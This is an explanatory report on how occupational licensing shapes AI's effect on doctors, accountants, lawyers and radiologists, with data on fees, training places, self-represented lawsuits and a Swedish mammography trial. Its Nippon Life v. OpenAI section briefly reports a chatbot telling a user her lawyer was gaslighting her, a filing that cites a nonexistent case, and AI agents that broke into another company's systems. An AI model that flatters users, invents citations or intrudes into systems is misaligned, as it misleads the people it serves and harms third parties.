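In medicine, the evidence of rent comes from the number of training places. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, who report that the American population grew 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at schools that award MDs grew 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The United States has 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.8. The count of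 places leaves out osteopathic schools and doctors trained abroad, and some of the rejected applicants would not have made good doctors. Even so, so many people are turned away that part of doctors' pay is probably rent.

### Whether clients get better work

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the classic case for protecting patients in 1963. Patients cannot easily judge a treatment beforehand, and often cannot judge it afterward, because some recover despite bad care and others die despite good care. A careful doctor who charges more cannot prove that the care is worth the price, so price competition may drive careful doctors out. Licensing gives patients some assurance that they cannot get for themselves.

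The health evidence supports Arrow in some cases. Anderson and co-authors, as summarized by the OECD, estimate that maternal deaths fell by 6–7% when American states began to license midwives. Tightening the rules for an already licensed occupation seems to do less good. A study of Air Force recruits found that those from states with stricter dental licensing did not have better teeth, and dental services cost 11% more in those states. The OECD also cites a review in which the studies that find benefits tend to examine the introduction of a license.

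The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists earlier research in its *Appendix C*. The list includes studies that found positive results, mixed results and no effect.

Licensing laws also restrict which tasks each profession may do. In states that limit what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor's supervision, a routine medical visit for a child costs 3–16% more.

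### What a license does to automation

A license can protect a professional's work even when a machine could do it. Suppose AI becomes able to do all five hours of work that a will used to take a lawyer. Without a licensing law, competition among AI suppliers would push the price down toward the cost of computing. If the law requires a lawyer to check every will, the price cannot fall below about $210, and the lawyer keeps one paid hour per will but still loses the other four.

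AI makes the old $1,000 fee for a will harder to protect, because a license limits the number of lawyers but not the number of wills each may write. If AI lets every lawyer write five times as many, the shortage of lawyers' time that supported the fee may disappear. The fee then survives only if something else weakens competition among lawyers. Bans on advertising do this by making it harder for clients to find a lawyer who charges less. Of the 50 countries in an OECD index, 29 restrict advertising by lawyers and 11 set minimum and maximum fees. Rules against outside ownership of law firms also weaken competition, because they keep away investors who might fund a cheaper, automated service.

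Licensing laws can force an AI supplier to sell to professionals instead of clients. A licensing board that treats the product as unlicensed practice can keep it off the market entirely. These laws give lawyers some power over the supplier, but lawyers may not keep the money AI saves, since a sole supplier could still charge them $800 per will.

Boards may also struggle to enforce such a veto. Allensworth says it is unclear whether a board should pursue the user or OpenAI if someone asks ChatGPT for a contract. She expects the legal profession to resist at first and later give up control of some work.

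Licensing boards resisted remote medical appointments for years and relaxed their rules only when the pandemic created overwhelming demand, though doctors still need a license in the patient's state. The OECD describes a similar change for taxis, where tests of drivers' knowledge of routes came to seem unnecessary once everyone had navigation apps. A state can also waive a licensing rule for a trial, as Utah has done for AI prescription renewals.

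The best argument for keeping a license holder involved is accountability. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose the right to practice, and many professionals must carry insurance against claims. An AI system has no license to lose, and an injured client may struggle to establish which company is responsible. So part of a lawyer's fee for checking an AI-written will is payment for taking on risk, not economic rent. But the client gets this protection only if the lawyer actually checks the will or can pay for the damage.

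### Accountants and spreadsheets

Accounting has already been through one wave of automation. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, came out in 1979 and took moments to do calculations that clerks had done by hand. The OECD reports that the United States now has 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980, but over 600,000 more accountants. Clients bought more analysis because it became cheaper and more sophisticated.

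Rising demand for analysis, along with a larger economy, explains the growth in accounting jobs after spreadsheets arrived better than licensing does. The raw job counts do not adjust for the size of the economy. Certified public accountants need a license and bookkeepers do not, but many accountants also work without one, and the law reserves only some tasks, chiefly audits, for certified accountants. Licensing boards could not block spreadsheets such as VisiCalc, because adding up figures requires no license.

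The clerks who lost their jobs did not necessarily get the new accounting jobs. A bookkeeper needed more education and had to pass an exam to become a certified accountant. Licensing probably affected who could move into the better-paid work more than it protected anyone from the software.

A license does not help people who have not yet been hired. Job prospects have worsened since 2022 for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including accounting. Accountants usually need a period of supervised work to get a license, so fewer people will qualify if firms hire fewer beginners.

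The OECD also summarizes a European Union survey of architects, engineers, lawyers and accountants in 12 countries, published in 2021. Respondents named cost and lack of skills as the main barriers to automation, but also saw regulation as an obstacle. They had mostly automated office work that does not require a license, such as invoicing and payments. Accountants and architects tended to see automated online services as competitors, while lawyers and engineers were more likely to see them as an addition to their own services. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the lawyers may have felt safe because the software of the time could do little legal work, whether or not the law protected them.

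## Lawyers and the ban on unlicensed practice

American states protect lawyers more broadly than accountants, reserving nearly all legal advice for license holders but only a few accounting tasks, such as audits. Giving such legal advice without a license is an offense called unauthorized practice of law. Most states also bar nonlawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees.

### What the two rules forbid

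*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes unlicensed practice as applying legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. Anyone may publish a guide to divorce law, but only a lawyer may tell a particular couple how that law applies to them. In some states, breaking this rule is a felony.

The ownership rules matter most for the small firms that serve individuals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues that these firms waste most of the working day because they cannot bring in outside investors to pay for central billing, marketing and customer service. She cites a 2017 report by Clio, which sells software to law firms. In an average eight-hour day, Clio's customers did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed for 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. At their average rate of $260 an hour, that comes to $416 a day, or $52 for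 each hour at work. Curl and colleagues estimate that the lawyers effectively received $25–40 an hour, presumably after office costs.

Clio sells a remedy for this problem, so its figures may overstate it. But even if lawyers were paid for twice as many hours as Clio reports, they would still be unpaid for most of the day. Hadfield thinks a large business could offer the same help for $30–50 an hour. AI could achieve part of that saving without giving legal advice, by finding clients, answering their messages and chasing payments, none of which requires a license.

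### From courtroom agents to corporations

The ban began as a rule about who could represent someone in court, and many early American states let almost anyone do it. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused to accept a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The judges relied on the state's Attorney Act, which they thought protected clients from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders".

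In the late 19th century, legal work spread from the courtroom to contracts and paperwork, and corporations began to do it without lawyers. These companies were much stronger competitors than individual unlicensed agents. Lawyers organized in state bar associations, and legislatures extended the ban to companies. Illinois passed its Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act in 1917.

LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents online, is a recent target of the ban. Customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, and it compensated them and changed its business practices. The North Carolina State Bar won a judgment in 2015 that set conditions on its services. Trademark lawyers in California sued it in 2017, and a New Jersey customer sued it in 2024. LegalZoom is still in business, so the ban did not keep automated documents off the market. But it made them riskier to sell and limited how much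 help the company could offer.

The federal appeals judge Bibas (2025) calls the American bar a cartel in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*. He argues that if the rules were meant to protect clients, the authorities would suspend and disbar incompetent lawyers, which they rarely do. That is a fair point about motives, but clients still need some protection from bad advice, whether from a person or a program.

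### Arizona and Utah

Arizona abolished its limits on who may own a law firm and share its fees. Utah set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses could apply for exemptions from both the ownership limits and the ban on unauthorized practice.

Lawyers and business groups petitioned the supreme courts of both states to restrict these programs. The Arizona court refused, and the number of authorized businesses grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. The Utah court raised its eligibility requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11 over the same period.

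Curl and colleagues, who take these counts from a Stanford report, consider the early evidence largely positive. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total, although critics worry about private equity owners and about investors who finance mass injury lawsuits. Complaints are a weak measure of quality, because legal clients, like patients, often cannot judge the work even afterward. A rising number of firms also doesn't show that prices fell. The two states do show how much depends on state supreme courts, which regulate lawyers and can shrink an experiment that brings in competitors.

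Seven states, possibly including some of the same ones, have taken a milder approach and licensed a new tier of legal helpers with less training than lawyers. Ten more are considering it. These helpers resemble the nurse practitioners in Autor's example. Washington State licensed technicians to advise on divorce and child custody, but Bibas thinks it allowed them to do too little to make much difference.

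### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper results

Curl is a Harvard law student, and Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton. They argue that even very advanced AI will not, by default, get clients the results they want for less money. AI can make motions and contracts cheap, but clients want a settled dispute or a completed deal. They attribute this to regulation, opponents who also do more work, and the limited speed of judges and other human decision-makers.

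Debt collection lawsuits show how regulation can block cheap help. American creditors and debt buyers filed about 4 million of them in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. New York lets defendants respond by checking boxes on a form, but the options include "laches", a defense based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to declare that the First Amendment protected them from the ban on unlicensed practice. It won an injunction in 2022 and lost it on appeal in September 2025.

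A chatbot could explain a legal defense such as laches at almost no cost, but its maker might be violating the ban on unlicensed practice. Curl and colleagues expect companies to be least willing to take this risk for people who cannot pay. So far the ban seems to be a weaker obstacle in practice than on paper, because anyone can already ask a general-purpose chatbot about a lawsuit.

Opponents would remain a problem even if every state repealed its ban. What matters in a lawsuit is often whether one side's lawyers do better than the other's, so extra work by both sides can cancel out. A standard economic model of contests illustrates this. Suppose two companies are fighting over *V* dollars, legal work costs *c* dollars an hour, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the work done. A company that buys *x* hours against an opponent's *y* hours can then expect

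net gain = *V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

Each company keeps adding hours until one more would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. When the two sides are equally matched, each buys *x* = *V* ÷ 4*c* hours. With $1 million at stake and work at $500 an hour, each side buys 500 hours, spends $250,000 and has an even chance of winning. If AI cuts the cost to $100 an hour, each side buys the equivalent of 2,500 hours but still spends $250,000 and has the same chance of winning.

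Clients gain nothing in this example, while lawyers and AI suppliers together receive as much as lawyers did before. In real lawsuits, clients should end up somewhat better off, because the strength of the evidence also matters and many courts limit the length of filings.

Curl and colleagues' main historical example is electronic discovery. Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. Computers made documents much easier to search, which should have made discovery cheaper, but they also multiplied the number of documents. Lawyers could exploit this by demanding far more than they needed, since the opponent pays for the search, or by hiding an important page among thousands of useless ones. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that litigants hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page that anyone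 uses at trial.

Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of 74%, or about 40% after inflation. This is weak evidence about digitization, because the companies reported their own costs, the figures include more than discovery, and some companies may have faced more lawsuits. Curl and colleagues concede that the data cannot establish the effect of digitization. Still, the figures show no sign of the large savings that better search tools might have brought.

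Lawyers also compete when they negotiate contracts, though less directly. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argues that the extra length was a valuable response to new legal risks. If he is right, some of the extra work may have been worth paying for.

The argument about opponents applies least to people who have no lawyer. In the example above, when the opponent buys 500 hours, a company's first hour of work adds $2,000 to its expected winnings and its 500th adds $500. Cheap help is worth most to someone who would otherwise do nothing, such as a debtor who never answers a lawsuit.

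Even if AI made all legal work nearly free, judges would still need time to decide cases. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He also calculates that moving all the $2.7 billion now spent on civil legal aid to the $9.4 billion federal court system would add at most 30% to its capacity. Some state courts have already responded to a flood of debt cases by letting assistants handle them under lax standards of evidence.

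Simpler procedures could relieve some of this pressure. Bibas cites a study of a California county where one courtroom handled about 5,000 small claims a year, with an average of 57 days between filing and trial. Contracts have a similar limit, because a company's managers and lawyers need time to understand what AI has drafted. They could sign without reading, as most people do with privacy policies. Curl and colleagues think human involvement is worth keeping, which they present as a value judgment.

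Wills avoid most of these difficulties. Estate planning usually involves no opposing party, and a judge does not have to approve a will when someone writes it. Curl and colleagues accept that AI will probably make such simple work cheaper. If lawyers or AI suppliers compete on price, clients are therefore more likely to receive the $790 saving from the earlier example than a similar saving on a lawsuit.

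### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, the American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practicing law in Illinois without a license (Nippon Life, 2026). The case may help settle whether the ban applies to chatbots.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer stopped her payments in 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024, and she gave up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer replied that the settlement made this impossible. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

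Nippon Life alleges that she then used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the lawsuit. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She later named the insurer in a second lawsuit and filed dozens more documents, one of which cited a court decision that does not exist.

Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000. It is asking the court to make OpenAI pay that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages, and to bar OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The case shows how a contest between opponents can be lopsided, since ChatGPT drafted Dela Torre's papers for little or nothing while the insurer paid to answer them.

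Only one of Nippon Life's three claims is based on licensing. The company also accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break a contract and of helping her abuse the legal process.

Nippon Life bases its licensing claim on the Attorney Act, which bars anyone without a license from practicing law in Illinois. It cites a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court definition that counts drafting court papers and giving clients any legal advice as the practice of law. Kalish thinks the 1917 act against corporations practicing law was the obvious choice, but Nippon Life did not use it. The court must therefore decide how a law written for unlicensed individuals applies to a company and its software.

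In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It said Dela Torre had every right to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that the judge in her own cases was the right person to assess her arguments. It also argued that a program that predicts the next words in a text cannot knowingly induce anyone to break a contract.

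Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, and that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it built and trained. The insurer alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The insurer also cited OpenAI's account of AI agents that broke into another company's systems, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, to show that AI can act with intent.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that it has any legal knowledge. The two claims are compatible, since a printed divorce guide can also help people without knowing any law. It is harder to decide whether ChatGPT is more like the guide or like an unlicensed friend who writes someone's brief, which Kalish says would clearly be illegal. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT drafted arguments for one person's case, which is closer to what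 the friend does.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case. On this view, the important question is whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to go beyond legal information, and neither ChatGPT's accuracy nor its disclaimers would settle the matter.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it in October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A win for Nippon Life on the licensing claim would protect Illinois lawyers from a competitor and might spare companies some weak lawsuits. People who use ChatGPT because they cannot afford a lawyer would lose the most.

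### More lawsuits without lawyers

Dela Torre is one of a rapidly growing number of people who represent themselves in court. For two decades, they brought about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, find that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, people representing themselves filed an average of about 23,000 lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

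Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, random variation alone could put the true 2026 share between about 13% and 23%.

Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Shah and Levy's 18% is close to that, although their abstract describes the sample only as complaints, which might include some by lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a lower figure of 13.9% for freely written complaints by self-represented people in two large categories of lawsuit, after subtracting the share that its method would have flagged before ChatGPT existed. This figure covers the whole period since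 November 2022, including the early years when few people used AI for this, so it may well be consistent with the higher estimates.

Neither figure shows how many of these people would have sued without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes Shah and Levy for relying on detection software and ignoring the economy. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that lawsuits by self-represented people also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, during and after the Great Recession. But that increase took six years, while the number of these lawsuits rose by about half between 2023 and 2025. Economic hardship could explain part of the recent increase, especially in consumer credit cases, but probably not most of it.

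Lawyers do not seem to have lost much work to these litigants. Cohen-Sasson finds that self-represented people filed an average of 4,152 federal cases per quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterward, while cases with a lawyer fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if AI caused that whole fall, it would account for less than half of the new self-represented cases. Most of the rest would be lawsuits that lawyers were not handling before.

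The new litigants have had little success in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of drafting used to discourage people with weak claims, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users where a lawyer might have advised them not to sue. The higher dismissal rate therefore does not prove that AI harms a good case.

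Shah and Levy find little change in outcomes overall. Roughly 20% of self-represented cases ended in a settlement before AI and 23% after. If that rate holds for the cases filed in 2025, about twice as many people a year now settle as before AI, although some of those settlements may be worth very little.

Courts and defendants bear much of the burden. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they did before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that may need a judge's attention.

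### Who is paid for the time AI saves

On October 31, 2026, delegates of New York's lawyers approved the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the association has told lawyers not to bill clients for time that AI saved them or that they spent learning a new AI tool.

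A New York lawyer who bills by the hour and spends one hour on a will instead of five should therefore charge for one hour. If the rate stays at $200 an hour, the client would get nearly the whole saving. But if AI cuts a firm's billed hours by a fifth, the firm can keep its revenue the same by raising its hourly rate by a quarter, as long as its clients stay.

Large firms have raised their rates. According to LexisNexis figures cited by Curl and colleagues, the median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, and some partners charged more than $2,300. The median rose by 5.4% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, faster than consumer prices in both years. LexisNexis sells legal software and gains when companies worry about their legal bills. Its figures also predate the strongest AI systems, so they are better evidence of the firms' bargaining power than of AI's effect on fees.

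Higher rates do not always bring higher profits, which also depend on the hours billed, salaries and payments to AI suppliers. Large firms have a good chance of keeping part of the saving from AI, because their clients may hesitate to switch to a cheaper firm while their opponents keep an expensive one. But corporate clients can also give more of the work to their own lawyers, who have access to the same AI.

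New lawyers are the most likely to lose out within the profession. DRI, an association of defense lawyers, warned in 2024 that AI could displace younger attorneys and deprive them of valuable experience. The payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 are of little help in testing this, because few Americans finish law school before 25.

The guidance on billing could make juniors less attractive to hire. When a firm bills by the hour, clients help pay for a junior's training by paying for slow, routine work. If the firm can bill for only the minutes that AI takes, it faces the same training problem as software firms. But in most states, young lawyers can open their own office as soon as they have a license. With AI to speed up the drafting, some might serve clients whom established firms have priced out.

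Survey forecasts are more optimistic. In a 2024 report by Thomson Reuters, 42% of legal professionals expected that within five years they would spend more time on work that requires judgment. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, and the result reflects lawyers' hopes or fears before most of them had much experience with AI. It does not show how many lawyers firms will need.

### People who now get no help

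Bibas points out that $200 an hour is too much for most people who want a divorce or face eviction, yet lawyers who charge it may struggle to pay for their offices, staff and research databases. He cites surveys in which Americans took no action on nearly 30% of their legal needs. In most other countries, he writes, trained helpers without a law license meet many of these needs.

Lawyers have long proposed closing the gap with free legal services. But volunteer lawyers meet only a small part of the need, and in 2011 all nine Supreme Court justices refused to guarantee a free lawyer to a father facing jail over unpaid child support. Bibas therefore looks to cheaper helpers, simpler procedures and AI, which he thinks is probably already better at legal work than people who represent themselves.

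He accepts that cheap help would hurt lawyers whose clients can barely afford a will or a divorce. He expects poor and middle-class people to gain more, because many of them now buy no legal services. He compares this with Uber, which took business from taxis but seems to have increased the total number of rides.

The federal data provide only weak support for this hope so far. Cohen-Sasson finds that the increase in self-represented lawsuits does not closely follow which groups have the least money. But poor people's legal problems mostly go to state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there, because the rules are simpler and the typical filing fee is about half the federal fee of $405. Many people in these courts need far less from AI than Dela Torre did. A defendant facing a meritless debt claim may only need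 AI to explain a form and remind them to return it on time.

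## Radiologists after ten years of AI

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Like lawyers, they need a license, which keeps outsiders from competing with them, but AI reached their work much earlier. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

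Those ten years are now over. Chicago Booth Review considers Hinton right about the technology, since AI is now an established part of medical imaging, but hospitals want more radiologists than they can find. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

### More radiologists, on higher pay

The number of AI products for radiology grew about as fast as Hinton could have expected. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school, counts 25 on the American market in 2016. By February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved 1,041, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article that the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics lab, republished.

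The number of active radiologists in the United States also grew, by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American employment as a whole grew at roughly the same rate. But hospitals would clearly like to hire more radiologists. In May 2026 a recruiting platform found 7,469 job ads for them, and a fifth of the ads had been open for more than 60 days. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

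Sources differ on radiologists' pay. Works in Progress gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape survey that puts the 2025 average at $571,000, up 9% in a year. The Medscape figures imply about $524,000 for 2024, so the Works in Progress figure may be for 2024. Consumer prices rose roughly 35% between 2015 and 2025, so the 48% increase is about 10% after inflation.

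### Reading images is only part of the job

The usual explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes a study in which an observer followed 14 diagnostic radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area. They spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, 12.7% planning how each scan should be done, and 43.8% on other work such as supervising scans, teaching, performing image-guided procedures and consulting other doctors. The rest was personal time.

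This explains why the job still exists but not why it grew. If AI did all the reading and nobody ordered more scans, hospitals would need about 36% fewer radiologist hours. The sample was also small, and the observer watched only day shifts. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who cofounded the company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. He must have had little time for meetings, so AI could take over most of a job like his.

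### AI that worked better in tests than in hospitals

Hospitals also had good reason not to trust the software. Most products detect one condition in one type of image. Works in Progress reports that their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data, partly because hospitals use different equipment. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

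American radiologists had already been through one such disappointment. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram on which they used it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare continued the extra payment until 2018, though the software seems to have done patients little good.

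Poor software explains the first years after 2016 better than it explains the present, because newer products have done well in a large trial. But many radiologists still don't use them. Issue Number One reports that about 30% used AI in their routine work in 2025, while Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% used it at all. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that using AI gives him more work because he has to check its output for errors. Radiology therefore does not yet show what happens to a profession when AI does most of its central task.

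### The physician's signature

A doctor usually has to sign the report even when the AI system is accurate. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone because they worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

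The FDA also demands much more evidence for software that works without a doctor. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products to meet this standard. It may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for damages from the software's mistakes if they followed the FDA's conditions. This gives clinics some of the protection they normally get from a malpractice insurer.

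As with lawyers and wills, these rules guarantee that a doctor looks at each scan but do not limit how many scans each doctor may sign. They can keep the profession from disappearing, but they cannot explain rising pay and thousands of vacancies, which require growing demand.

### Faster scans and more of them

Radiologists had become more productive before AI, when many hospitals replaced film around 2000 with digital images that doctors could view immediately on a screen. At one Canadian hospital, the number of scans per radiologist rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch.

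Works in Progress places that hospital in Vancouver, but Ridley (2003), in *RIS-PACS integration delivers improved interpretation, reporting times*, reported that the lead researcher worked at the University of Montreal Hospital. The CT figure needs some caution. An earlier version by Lepanto, Paré and colleagues (2005), in *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation*, gives a gain of 46% and notes that the hospital introduced faster CT scanners at the same time. Scans per radiologist also rise whenever the same staff receive more scans, so the measure mixes faster reading with higher demand.

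According to Works in Progress, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch. For emergency patients who had gone home, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors have more reason to order a scan when the results come back in time to affect treatment.

The veterans' hospital in Baltimore provides a better test, because similar hospitals kept using film. Between 1993 and 1996, as Baltimore went digital, scans per inpatient day rose by 82%. They rose by 38% at a comparable hospital in Philadelphia that still used film, and by 11% at veterans' hospitals nationwide. This is only one hospital, but the difference is large.

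Other hospital workers fared worse. AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* describes a London teaching hospital that went digital in 2003. Scans rose by 30% and the number of radiologists rose from 32 to 37, while the number of clerical staff fell from 35 to 27. Spreadsheets similarly led to more accountants and fewer bookkeepers.

AI may not increase demand in the same way. Faster reading shortens a patient's wait only if reading causes the delay. Hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area are short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the region has 2,920 of them, about 600 fewer than is normal for a labor market of its size. Jones runs training programs for these workers and so has an interest in reporting a shortage, but an AI system that reads images cannot position a patient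 in a scanner.

Demand has also grown for reasons unrelated to technology. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Aging explains only a small part of this rise, though many people attribute the rise to it. Issue Number One reports that older people have at least twice as many scans as others, and the share of Americans aged 65 and over rose from about 16% in 2018 to about 18% now. If they have twice as many scans as everyone else, that change adds just under 2% to the number of scans per person, and if they have three times as many, it adds about 3%. Population growth adds roughly another 4%.

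Most of the 25% must therefore come from doctors ordering more scans for patients of the same age. Emergency doctors often send patients for a scan to save time or to protect themselves against lawsuits. More Americans also have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act. AI may have contributed by making scans quicker, but its share is probably small because so many radiologists don't use it.

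### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what good AI can do in radiology comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms, and one read the rest.

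In the interim results, published in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 compared with 109,692). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group.

For the final results, the researchers waited two years to see which women developed cancer after a clear mammogram. Screening with AI had caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for normal screening. About 1.5% of the women without cancer in each group had a false alarm. Between screenings, 82 cancers appeared in the group screened with AI and 93 in the other group, but the difference could be due to chance.

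These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterward. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no trouble for years, if ever. Lund University describes most of them as small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, the stage at which doctors hope to find a dangerous cancer. The trial makes it likely that patients benefited, but it does not show whether fewer women will die.

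### What 44% less reading would do to jobs

Most of the saving in Sweden came from dropping the second reader. At least one radiologist still reads every scan, so the method cannot cut reading by more than half. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so they would save little by adopting it unless the rules also let software clear some scans without a doctor.

Suppose regulators and insurers allowed that, and AI cut the reading of all kinds of images by 44%. If the Vancouver figures are typical, the saving in working time would be

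share of time spent reading × cut in reading = 0.364 × 0.44 ≈ 0.16

With no growth in scans, a hospital group with 100 radiologists would then need only 84. A company whose radiologists only read scans would need 56 out of 100. Employers could make most of these cuts without dismissals, by leaving vacancies open and hiring fewer newly trained radiologists, much as software firms seem to have done with junior developers. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so people who began it when jobs were plentiful could finish with few to choose from.

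If scans kept increasing, the loss would be temporary. There would be enough work for 100 radiologists again, rather than 84, once scans and the other work that comes with them had grown by 19% (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19). At the 2018–2025 growth rate, that would take five to six years. A larger cut in reading, or repeated cuts as AI improves, would take much longer to make up.

### Who has gained so far

Radiologists have gained higher pay, but mostly because they are scarce, not because AI made them more productive. The number of training places limits how many people can enter the profession, so when demand rises, pay rises before the number of radiologists does. But Chang told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists have more studies to read every year, get paid less for each one and burn out. His company sells software to overworked radiologists, but the 25% increase in caseloads supports his claim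 that they have more to read.

Lower payments per scan benefit Medicare and private insurers, but they do not necessarily reduce total spending. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the payment per scan must fall by 20% to keep total spending the same. There is also no good evidence that AI lowered these payments. It is unclear whether patients pay less, because research on radiology AI has concentrated on accuracy and workload rather than prices.

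Patients have gained most clearly in Sweden, where many regions have begun to use AI in breast screening. Breast radiologists are in short supply there, so the hours AI saves can go to other patients. American patients have better access to scans than they did when images were on film, but some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month.

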